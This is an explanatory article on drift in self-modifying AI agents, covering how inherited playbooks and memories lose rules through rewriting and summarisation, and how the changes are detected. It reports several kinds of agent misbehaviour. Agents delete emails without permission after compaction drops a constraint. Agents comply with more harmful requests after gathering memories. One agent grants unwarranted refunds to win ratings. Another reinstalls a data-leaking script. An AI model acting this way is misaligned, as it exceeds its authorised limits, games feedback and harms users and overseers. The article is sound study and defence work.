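# Drift in self-modifying agents: how inherited prompts and playbooks change, and how the changes are detected

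## What a child agent inherits and what counts as drift

A self-modifying agent is an AI agent that can change the instructions, memory, tools or code that govern its later behaviour. Some rewrite their own files between tasks, while others start new agents, called children, from a copy or revision of those files. In both cases, text passes from one version to the next, and with each passage, called a generation, the text can lose a rule or gain a wrong lesson. Drift occurs when such changes move an agent away from the version that somebody approved and nobody authorised the change as a whole.

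### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and in most agents they don't change afterwards. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Phronix*, describe the model as stateless and stochastic, meaning that it samples a new answer on every call and retains nothing from earlier calls, so the caller must put anything it needs from them back into the prompt. Whatever makes today's agent the same agent as yesterday's is therefore stored in files outside the model.

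The software that handles those files is the harness. At each step it selects the instructions and notes that will fit into a prompt of limited length, lists the tools the model may call, runs the call the model writes, and adds the result to the prompt for the next step. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula Agent = Model + Harness, where "harness" covers everything except the model, including the prompts and even the setting that picks the model. A narrower definition, in which the harness is only the software that loads the prompts, is more convenient for tracing inheritance.

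OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to WhatsApp, Discord and similar apps, is a good example because so much of it is public. The Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by a Northeastern University group that runs several such agents, lists the files: SOUL.md for personality and values, AGENTS.md for operating rules, MEMORY.md for long-term notes, plus daily logs and a set of skills. All of these are plain text that the agent can edit. OpenClaw's default *AGENTS.md* contains the line "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity."

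### What passes to the child

The inherited configuration is everything a child receives except model weights. It has six main parts.

| Part | What it holds | Who can write to it | How easily a person can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Identity, standing rules, limits | The agent's maker and its operator; in OpenClaw, the agent too | Easily: plain text |
| Playbook | Steps, facts and lessons for one kind of task | People, and often the agent after a task | Easily, though checking it against the world takes work |
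| Skills | Packaged instructions, sometimes with scripts | Outside publishers, the operator, the agent | Instructions easily; scripts need a programmer |
| Memory | Notes on past sessions, preferences, decisions | Mostly the agent | Entry by entry, but the effect of an entry is hard to predict |
| Tool definitions | Each tool's name, description and input format | Whoever runs the tool's server | Short text, often outside the agent's folder |
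| Harness code | Prompt assembly, permissions, the main loop | Developers; in a few projects, the agent | With a programmer's knowledge |

Copying an agent's workspace folder copies only part of the agent. OpenClaw keeps the main configuration, credentials, session records and centrally managed skills in a separate directory, according to its documentation page *Agent workspace*. A child built from the workspace alone gets its parent's prompts and notes but uses whatever settings its new host has.

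A file on disk does not always reach the model in full. When OpenClaw builds the prompt, by default it truncates any instruction file longer than 20,000 characters and limits these files to 60,000 characters in total. If a required file is missing, it inserts a marker and continues. In the Agent Skills format, which the AI company Anthropic introduced and a growing number of products now use, the agent at first sees only each skill's name and description. It reads the instructions when a task matches, so a child can inherit an exact copy of a skill and never read its instructions.

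Tool definitions may never have been in the parent's folder. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, the server that offers a tool also supplies its name, description and input format. The later revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), keeps those fields, and in both versions a server can send a message when its list of tools changes.

Being able to read a part is a different thing from being able to judge what it will do. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, makes this the basis of a score for how hard each layer of an agent is to govern:

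$$g = \frac{\mu \, c \, (1 - r)}{o + \varepsilon}$$

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects what comes after, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, o is how easily someone can observe it, and ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. With Tallam's values, a self-description file scores 0.02 and memory scores 0.61, even though the self-description changes more often. Tallam chose these values for illustration rather than measuring them, so only the ordering deserves much attention. The ordering seems right, because anyone can compare two versions of a one-page character file, while a reviewer can read all 400 stored notes without knowing which one will affect a decision.

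A rule in a prompt guides the model but cannot force it to comply. In the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. To block an action whatever the model decides, Anthropic directs users to permission settings and to hooks, which the harness runs before a tool call. A child agent that inherits the rule forbidding an action, but not the setting that blocked it, has the same playbook as its parent but weaker protection.

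### Two kinds of descent

An agent can revise itself by replacing its old files with new ones, so there is only one agent at a time. Seong and colleagues propose automating this, though so far without experiments. In their design, a worker agent attempts a task, an evaluator agent diagnoses the failures and scores the attempt, and a third agent edits the worker's harness, each time starting from the best-scoring version. Everyday revision is less orderly. When some browser components vanished from a Bau Lab machine after a restart, the agents reinstalled them and wrote a startup script to prevent a repeat, which later sessions inherited.

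*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "self-evolving" for systems that change themselves towards some measure of success, keep the changes across sessions, and do so without a person approving each step. This definition excludes an agent that merely appends every conversation to its memory. The exclusion is unhelpful for someone guarding an inherited configuration, because the accumulated conversations also change what the next session reads. The paper also draws a distinction that is more useful here, between edits to text, which people can reverse, and changes to weights, which they cannot precisely undo.

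An agent can also start a separate child and keep running alongside it. Correcting the parent's files then does nothing for a child that already has its own copy. Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program for agents that pay for their own computing, is an extreme example. According to its README, an agent writes its own identity file, SOUL.md, and keeps revising it. A successful agent sets up a new machine, funds a wallet for the child, writes the child's first instructions (a "genesis prompt") and lets it run. The README places three laws above everything else: never harm, earn your existence, and never deceive but owe nothing to strangers. It labels them "Immutable. Propagated to every child." The developers also promise a log of every self-edit and protected files that no agent can modify.

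These are the project's own claims, and the README includes no test of them. Even if true, they cover only part of what a child inherits. Each child receives a copy of the laws, but its parent composes its genesis prompt, and the child then writes its own SOUL.md. A lineage (the recorded chain of versions from the first agent to the present one) could keep the three laws word for word for fifty generations while everything that gives them practical meaning changed.

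A child can also be a helper that exists only for one job. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a main agent can hand a task to a subagent, whose conversation normally starts fresh. The parent passes on only what it writes in a single prompt. A "fork" copies the whole conversation so far. A warning the user gave earlier therefore reaches a fork automatically, but it reaches an ordinary subagent only if the parent repeats it in the prompt.

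### A playbook for a failing replica

The playbook below and the agent that uses it are invented. The agent looks after a company's database. One server, the primary, accepts new data. Two others, the replicas, hold continuously updated copies of it. Replication lag is how many seconds a replica is behind the primary.

1. The primary is db-1; the replicas are db-2 and db-3.
2. Normal replication lag is under 2 seconds.
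3. The nightly backup starts at 02:00 and raises lag on db-3 to about 20 seconds. This is not a fault.
4. Each replica keeps its logs on a separate small disk, which usually fills up first.
5. Record the lag on both replicas, with the time.
6. Check free space on the failing replica's disks.
7. Read the replica's error log before changing anything.
8. Stop sending users' queries to the failing replica.
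9. Restart replication on the replica and wait five minutes.
10. If the lag is not falling, rebuild the replica from the latest backup.
11. Never restart the primary while replication lag exceeds 30 seconds.
12. Compare row counts before declaring recovery.

The first four rules are facts and the next six are steps. Rule 11, the only prohibition, concerns the risk that data the replicas had not yet copied may be lost if the primary fails to come back. Rule 12, the only sanity check, would catch a replica that shows no lag but is missing a million rows.

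### When a change is drift

Deleting rule 11 doesn't change the agent's behaviour on most days, because the agent usually has no reason to restart the primary. The deletion may affect its behaviour later, when it does have a reason.

Real revisions also show that changing a skill's text does not always change the agent's behaviour. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skills and built requests that called for a rule a maintainer had added. Across 16 open models, the added rule raised compliance by 41 percentage points on average, but about one in five rule-model pairs showed no detectable gain. When four agents could choose whether to open the skill, they kept only about half of the improvement in taking the required action. Every request in the study needed the rule, so the share of edits with no visible effect is presumably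 higher in ordinary use. The underlying reason, according to *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), is that the agent implicitly decides whether and how to follow each instruction, so reading a skill is not enough to find its defects.

A child agent that inherits its parent's file unchanged may also behave differently if it runs on a different model. One added line in Wang and colleagues' collection required the agent to read a project index. With that line in the prompt, one model complied in all five of its answers, while the 16 models together complied in 43 of 80.

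Memory can have a similar effect even when the prompt is unchanged. Tallam gave an agent a self-description that favoured careful, hedged answers, swapped it for one that favoured brisk, decisive ones, let memories accumulate, and then restored the original. A second model scored the briskness of the answers at 2.0 at baseline, 7.0 under the edited description, and 5.4 after the restoration. By that measure, 68% of the shift survived ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68), although the file a reviewer would check first had its approved wording again. The experiment had only five tasks and one model family, and the memories came from users who rewarded speed, so they probably acted as a second set of instructions. In a follow-up, two other models shifted in the same direction, but Tallam concedes that any extra text in the prompt might have produced that result.

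The size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, gave two coding agents 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Adding one sentence that gave existing code precedence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

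Xu and Wu's stale files are also a borderline case for the definition of drift. If the company moves its nightly backup to 04:00, rule 3 becomes false even though nobody has edited it, and the agent keeps relying on it. Neither the text nor the agent's habits have drifted, but the outcome is still wrong. In 20 of 80 runs without the extra sentence, one of Xu and Wu's agents rewrote existing code to fit the outdated file, and in 17 of those runs the project's own tests then failed.

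A change counts as an authorised improvement rather than drift if somebody with the authority to approve it has done so, which the file itself does not show. Suppose a database administrator tests a faster network, raises the limit in rule 11 from 30 seconds to 60, and records the new file as the baseline, the approved version against which people compare later ones. This is an authorised improvement. If the agent instead made the same edit because a restart at 45 seconds happened to go well, it would be drift, even though the two files would be identical and so have the same hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. Even if an agent added a thirteenth rule that every engineer would welcome, the addition would be drift until somebody with the authority to do so adopted it.

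An agent can drift even when a reviewer approves every step. Tallam calls the typical failure "compositional drift", a build-up of updates that each look reasonable locally. Rule 11 might become "avoid restarting the primary while lag is high", then "check lag before restarting the primary", then half a sentence inside rule 9. A reviewer could approve each edit as tidying, though nobody had agreed to delete the prohibition. Comparing the latest version with the original twelve rules would show the deletion as a single change, but comparing each version with the previous one would not.

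## Losing rules when a playbook is rewritten or summarised

A playbook can lose a rule that no one decided to remove. This often happens when an agent rewrites the whole file to add something else.

### Why the next rewrite cannot restore a lost rule

Suppose the database agent has learned that one replica's backup now takes an hour, and the harness prompts the model for an updated playbook. The model receives the old twelve rules and the new lesson, then writes a complete new file one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. No program copies the old rules across, so rule 11, the ban on restarting the primary during high lag, appears in the new file only if the model writes it out again. The model may shorten any rule, merge it with a neighbour or leave it out. A rule that had no bearing on the latest task is easy to leave out, and the file reads just as smoothly without it.

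The harness then saves the new file over the old one. If $T_n$ is the playbook after $n$ rewrites, $E_n$ is the latest experience and $M$ is the model, then

$$T_{n+1} = M(T_n, E_n)$$

The original playbook, $T_0$, is an input to the first rewrite only. If $T_1$ lacks a rule, the model can put it back into $T_2$ only by guessing it or by learning it again from experience. Some rules are easy to relearn. For example, an agent that has lost rule 1 can find out from the servers which one is the primary. But the servers hold no record that somebody chose a limit of 30 seconds, and an agent could relearn rule 11 from experience only after the data loss that the rule is meant to prevent.

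### Context collapse and the use of small edits

A single rewrite can remove most of a playbook's rules. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do errands by writing code for simulated email, music and payment apps. The agent used an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites the entire collection of lessons at each step. At step 60 the collection held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the collection to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no collected lessons.

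Zhang and colleagues call this kind of loss context collapse. One rewrite removed 99.3% of the playbook's text, and the agent then did worse than it would have with no notes. This is a single case, and the long version had raised accuracy by only three percentage points, so much of it probably didn't matter for these tasks. Accuracy fell by less than ten points even though nearly all the text was gone, so someone who watched only the score might have blamed a bad batch of tasks.

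Brevity bias is a slower version of the problem, in which automatic prompt improvers tend to settle on short, generic instructions. In earlier work on prompts for writing software tests, for example, repeated optimisation kept producing lines like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

ACE avoids rewriting the whole playbook. It stores the playbook as separate entries, each with an identifier and counters for how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. One model call attempts the task and notes which entries helped or misled it. A second extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third writes those lessons as a few new entries. Ordinary program code then merges them into the playbook, so entries that aren't edited stay the same word for word.

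With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA, a method that evolves whole prompts, reached 46.4%. Those figures compare entire systems, but a separate test isolated the effect of ACE's small, incremental edits. On AppWorld's normal-difficulty tasks, the plain agent averaged 53.3%, ACE without incremental edits 56.9%, and full ACE 70.3%, so these edits accounted for 13.4 of the 17 points gained. They were also faster, with ACE taking 91.5% less time than Dynamic Cheatsheet to adapt its playbook on a financial labelling task.

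These are all task scores, not counts of surviving rules, and ACE still deletes entries. It merges entries that look similar in meaning, and when the playbook exceeds its length limit, it prunes older or less useful ones. Rules 9 and 11 of the database playbook both concern restarts and replication lag, so ACE might merge them even though one requires a restart and the other forbids one. Rule 11 could also be pruned, because an agent that has had no reason to restart the primary for a year will not have marked it as helpful. Safety rules stored in a playbook of this kind should be exempt from merging and pruning.

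### What repeated rewriting does to a text

Other researchers have run long chains of rewrites meant to preserve the meaning. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate documents of 100 to 200 words from English into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 documents each from book summaries, film scripts and news. Another model split each result into single claims and checked them against the original.

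Round trips through French, German and Dutch did little damage, while Thai did the most. In the harshest version, two models took turns at random and each round passed through four languages. After ten rounds, only 5.4% of the claims still matched the source. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the text described a bus receiving a $50,000 fine. After a hundred, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation. The figure of 50,000 remained in the text, but it no longer referred to the car's value. A playbook could similarly keep its "30 seconds" while losing what the 30 seconds limits.

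Paraphrase chains are closer to playbook rewriting than translation chains are, because agents rarely translate their playbooks. Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase 30 news articles 100 times in succession, telling them to preserve the full meaning. The wording quickly moved away from the original. Factual accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the hundredth version.

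They also tested two remedies on the translation chains. The first was to lower the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature near zero, accuracy in the French chain fell slightly over the first two rounds and then held steady, probably because a nearly deterministic model soon arrives at a wording that it reproduces unchanged. At 1.0, accuracy kept falling. The second remedy was a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail, and it preserved more than a bare request to translate. Both tests used 30 articles and one small model from 2024, so the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size.

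Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, wanted to know where such chains end up. They started from 20 texts and ran chains of 50 steps with six models, asking each model to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property they fitted a line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

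$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0$$

If $s$ lies between −1 and 1, repeating the chain pulls the text towards the value $I/(1-s)$, which they call an attractor, with strength $1-s$. At a strength of 1, the starting text has no effect on where the chain ends. They found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. The pull was weakest when the task was to rephrase the text and strongest when it was to continue it. A higher temperature strengthened the pull in the more constrained tasks. This suggests that "improve this playbook" is a riskier instruction than "add this line and change nothing else".

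Reading difficulty barely changed after one pass but changed a great deal over many, so a rewriting prompt that works in a single trial may still fail over fifty generations. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer, so a playbook can lose its original content even as it grows.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour, raises a serious objection to experiments of this kind. In its reruns of five experiments under stricter rules, effects such as the telephone-game decay vanished or reversed. One of its criticisms is that people who retell a story remember and interpret it, whereas the simulated agents only paraphrase a message without any memory. This undermines conclusions about human gossip but matters much less here, because an agent that rewrites an inherited file is paraphrasing a text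 whose earlier versions it cannot remember. Letting the rewriting model consult those earlier versions may reduce the loss of rules.

### Cautious statements become certain

A rule can also survive with its meaning changed. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether models preserve how sure a text sounds. They gave five models 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, and another model judged whether the original or the new version expressed more certainty. Human judges often disagreed with one another on this task, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the judging model matched the human consensus better than the average human judge did.

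A single paraphrase changed the expressed certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model, and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues then had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. Most of the change in the scientific sentences came in the first pass, but changes in the radiology sentences kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain than the originals after one pass and 40% after five.

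Low temperature made this problem worse. When the models always chose the most likely next word, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty. The models dropped more hedges, perhaps because the most likely way to word a claim is to state it flatly. Setting the temperature to zero therefore does not reduce every kind of drift, although it kept facts more stable in the translation chains.

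Stricter prompts helped only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and leave the level of certainty unchanged, the share of distorted paraphrases of scientific findings fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The instruction about certainty mostly evened out the errors, so models lowered certainty about as often as they raised it.

Rule 4 of the database playbook is that the log disk "usually" fills up first. If a rewrite drops "usually", an agent that finds free space on the log disk has less reason to check the other disks.

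### What summaries of long sessions leave out

An agent can lose a rule through compaction, without editing any file. When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, the harness has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which the harness had compacted the context at least once. One model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before the compaction, and another judged whether the next summary contained them. The summaries kept about 81% of the constraints, or 75.5% according to a judge from a different model family. They omitted 6.2% of feature requirements (what to build), 35.9% of process instructions (how to work) and 36.8% of scope exclusions (what to leave alone).

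If a summary drops an instruction such as "do not touch the payments folder", the agent can't recover it from the files, though it can recover much of what the user wanted from the code of a half-built feature. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can often continue without the constraints, but not correctly.

Rules were also lost in their controlled runs on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no deriving the new program from the old one or wrapping it. Although the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.51. The benchmark scores did not reveal these omissions. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude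 Opus 4.6 hardly changed across a wide range of settings for how early compaction starts.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, report a much lower figure. On their benchmark, CONPACT, only 17% of constraints survived on average. Several differences in design help to explain the gap:

- **What counts as a constraint.** More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requirements. CONPACT covers only side constraints, which someone could remove without changing the goal of the task. The fairer comparison is with process instructions, of which 64% survived.
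- **Where the constraint appears.** CONPACT's standard test puts one of 15 handwritten constraints into the first message of a conversation of about 100,000 tokens on other subjects. Nobody mentions it again. In a real session, the user may repeat an instruction and the agent's work may refer to it.
- **What writes the summary.** CONPACT mainly tested open models, some of them small, along with two cruder methods that kept almost nothing. The real sessions came from users of Claude Code.

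Artificial placement cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints already present in real software requests, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Retention depends heavily on the summarising model and the type of conversation. With GPT-5.4-mini alone, it ranged from 98% in one setting to 6.7% in another, so neither 81% nor 17% is a safe estimate for an untested agent. Process constraints survived least often in both studies, and in CONPACT this was true under every summariser.

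In a smaller experiment, the same group told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted user message told it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the 75 that had lost it. The agent still deleted nothing without permission in 47 of those 75 sessions, so a few good sessions after compaction are poor evidence that the summary kept the constraint. Restating the constraint reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

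Emphasising a constraint helps a little. With one summariser, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9.1% to 22.0%. Asking the summariser to look for constraints also helped, but in the chat setting it still kept fewer than 40%. Keeping the constraints out of the summary altogether worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any constraints into a separate list and attach that list to each summary. As in ACE, the rules then no longer depend on a model writing them out again. Retention rose above 90% in all three of their controlled settings. Given a choice between an action that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it, the downstream model chose correctly at least 93% of the time with the list, compared with about 54% without it.

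### Memories that lose the limits on their use

A note in an agent's memory can be accurate and still mislead if it omits who said something and what the agent may do with the information. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse. For example, if a third party reports that the user lives in Seattle, an agent may remember the report but should not use it to update the user's profile. A note that says only "The user lives in Seattle" omits both the source and this restriction.

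They built 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it directly, while in the other it came from a tool, an outside document or the agent's own suggestion. They tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from widely used products, each with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories gave a claim more authority than its source allowed. The remaining combination avoided this error only because it recorded none of the unauthorised claims.

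On average, the models made this error in 17.8% of the unauthorised cases. They kept the claim in only 26% of those cases, so about two-thirds of the claims that got into memory had lost their limits. Zhan and colleagues then gave other agents notes without the limits, along with a task that invited them to act on the claim, and the agents took the unauthorised action 50.3% of the time.

Instructions and labels worked well here, unlike with certainty. Models required to keep the claim removed its limits in 55.8% of cases. When the instructions also required them to record the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim, the rate fell to 9.9%. In a complete system, attaching an automatically predicted authority label to each note cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, with almost no change in how often the agent completed legitimate tasks. This result comes from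 one system with one fixed policy about which sources carry authority, so other systems may not reach zero.

The same thing could happen to the database playbook. Suppose the agent once suggested raising the limit in rule 11 to 60 seconds and nobody replied. A later note might read "The restart limit is 60 seconds". That number comes from the conversation, but no one approved the new limit.

### How losses add up over several summaries

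If each summary independently keeps a given type of rule with probability $r$, the share left after $n$ summaries is $r^n$. The rates from the real coding sessions give these results:

| Type of constraint | After 1 summary | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature requirements | 93.8% | 83% | 73% |
| Process instructions | 64.1% | 26% | 11% |
| Scope exclusions | 63.2% | 25% | 10% |

After three summaries, an agent would keep most of its rules about what to build (0.938³ = 0.83) but only about a quarter of its rules about how to build it (0.641³ = 0.26). Only the first column contains measured values. The rest are calculated on the assumption that all rules of a type are equally likely to be lost and that each summary drops rules independently of the others.

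Both assumptions may be wrong. Some rules may be more likely to survive because they are short or because the agent uses them constantly. Suppose that 64.1% of process instructions always survive and the others always vanish at the first summary. The survival rate at the first summary would be the same, but 64.1% would still remain after the third or the thirtieth. If each rule has its own fixed chance of survival, the share left after three summaries must be between 26% and 64%.

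The ProgramBench runs suggest that some rules are more likely to survive summarising than others. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules. If every summary dropped each remaining rule independently at that rate, 2.9 rules would be missing by the tenth summary, but Salle and colleagues found 1.93 missing by then and 2.65 by the thirtieth. The comparison is rough because different models compacted at different rates, so the later averages come from a different mix of runs.

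Rules can also disappear faster than the calculation predicts, because a summariser may be more likely to drop a rule that has already weakened from "never" to "avoid" and lost its number. The count resets when a user repeats the rule or the harness reloads the original file.

### How the loss shows in the files

Rule 11 has most of the features that these studies associate with loss. It is a prohibition, the agent can usually finish its work without it, and the agent could not rediscover it by inspecting the servers. The risk of losing it depends on where the agent keeps it. If the harness puts the playbook file back into the prompt after every compaction, a poor summary does no lasting harm. The rule is at risk when the agent has read the playbook only once, early in a session, and later rewrites the file, or writes a child's first instructions, from a summary of that session. If the summary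 omits the rule, the inherited configuration will omit it too.

Each sort of loss leaves a different mark. The examples here are invented:

| Loss | Approved text | Later text | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | All twelve rules | "Diagnose the replica carefully, then restart replication." | A sharp fall in file size between two versions |
| Missing prohibition | "Never restart the primary while replication lag exceeds 30 seconds." | No such line | Fewer uses of "never", "only" and "until", with the steps intact |
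| Missing hedge | "usually fills up first" | "fills up first" | Fewer uses of "usually", "may" and "about" |
| Missing limit on use | "The agent suggested 60 seconds; nobody has approved it." | "The limit is 60 seconds." | Notes with no source or approval |

A program can run simple counts like these on every new version with little computation, provided it compares each version with both the approved original and the previous version. The counts will miss a rule that keeps its "never" and its number but now applies to the wrong server.

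Permanent identifiers make a missing rule easier to spot. If each entry keeps its number and software applies the edits, deleting rule 11 leaves a gap between 10 and 12. A model that rewrites the whole file will probably renumber the list, so the row-count check that was rule 12 becomes rule 11 and no gap remains.

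## Learning wrong or narrow lessons from experience

An agent can make its playbook worse by adding rules, even if it keeps all the original ones. It usually writes new rules after finishing a task, when it has a record of what it did and some sign of whether the task went well.

### From a finished task to a new rule

An agent may judge whether an attempt succeeded by a passed test, a customer's rating or its own assessment. Some harnesses have a model read the record of the attempt and write a short lesson, while others save the record itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a setup in which the agent stores attempts that received good feedback, and the harness later retrieves those closest in meaning to a new task. The feedback covers the whole attempt, so a model writing a lesson has to guess which action caused the result.

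Suppose db-2 falls 45 seconds behind, the agent breaks rule 11 by restarting the primary, and the lag disappears, perhaps because a long query finished at that moment. If the agent then writes "Restarting the primary clears replication lag", it has made a general rule from one lucky case, and the new rule contradicts rule 11. A workaround can also become standard procedure. If the row-count tool is down one night and the agent skips rule 12 without consequences, it may write "Recovery is complete when lag is under 2 seconds". Other lessons are correct at first but become wrong when the system changes. "Use Sunday's backup, because the nightly ones are incomplete" is good advice until somebody repairs the nightly backups.

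### The misevolution experiments

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, coined the term misevolution for self-improvement that goes in an unintended direction and leads to undesirable or harmful results. They examined changes an agent can make to its model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of model calls it uses for a task). In several tests, they gave an agent the same harmful requests before and after a period of ordinary work. In one, a coding agent spent three rounds repairing real software and summarising its strategies. In another, an optimiser adjusted a workflow for 20 rounds to raise its score on programming exercises.

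| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent's memory | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory in sales, service, medical and finance cases | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Coding workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
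| Coding workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The 71.8% is an average over several leading models on 40 cases. In one medical case, past patients had rated reassurance highly, and the agent suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. Shao and colleagues wrote the memories for these cases by hand, so the figure measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often an agent would build up such a record by itself.

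Shao and colleagues ran a longer simulation that suggests how that could happen. A customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and every ten rounds they gave it ten test queries. Its safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and that it then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This is one run with a small test set, but it is the clearest published example of an agent turning a single lucky case into a policy.

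Retraining a model on data it had generated also made it less safe, but only gradually. Although weights are not part of the inherited configuration, the difference in speed matters for monitoring. Monthly tests have a fair chance of catching a slow decline, but an agent can learn a bad lesson the day after a clean test and follow it for the rest of the month.

The optimised workflow made three independent attempts at each task and had a model choose the best. This looked harmless, but when the request was harmful, the model tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous.

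Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could build a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, where a security flaw would matter. On average, eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of the pairs, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In a separate example, an agent built a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The 65.5% figure has no baseline for comparison, so it is better evidence that agents are careless with tools than that reuse makes them more careless.

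The remedies helped but did not restore the original behaviour. The cautionary prompt for memory told the agent to use past experiences only for reference and to decide independently. A similar warning about outside software raised one model's refusal to adopt code with hidden malicious parts from 7.28% to 69.0%. Shao and colleagues also proposed scanning each new tool for flaws and checking it again at each reuse, but did not test this.

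### Harmless work and harmful examples

The coding agent's memory came from legitimate repairs, and other agents have also become less safe after harmless work. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models collect experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. Every model carried out more of the harmful tasks than before. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, complied with 64% of harmful web requests when it had memories in its prompt, up from 48%.

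Longer prompts can make models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. With these instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate was 49%, and the other models also stayed near their starting points on the web tests. The content of the memories therefore seems to be responsible. Nearly all of it describes how to get things done, with very little about when to stop. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

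Part of the effect comes from greater competence. Zhao and colleagues inspected cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly taught the agent the correct output format. The agent had previously seemed safe partly because it failed at the harmful task, which it could now complete.

Adding records of refusals to the agents' memory limited the rise in unsafe behaviour. But the agents then failed ordinary tasks more often, apparently because they refused too much.

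In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied saved skills. They tested 21 combinations of four agents and several learning methods, all using the same model, on 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence had nine malicious tasks, nine related but harmless ones, and finally three harmless ones in a new session where only the skill library remained. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This drop at first appears to contradict the claim that harmless experience is dangerous.

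Zhao and colleagues found that an agent with harmless memories agreed to harmful requests more often. Mao and colleagues instead tested whether an agent would cause harm when nobody had requested it, which rarely happened unless the agent had saved a harmful procedure earlier. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent for an automatic script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and tells it to save the script as the team's standard. Much later, someone setting up a fresh copy of the project asks for "the standard" scripts, and the agent installs the leaking script again.

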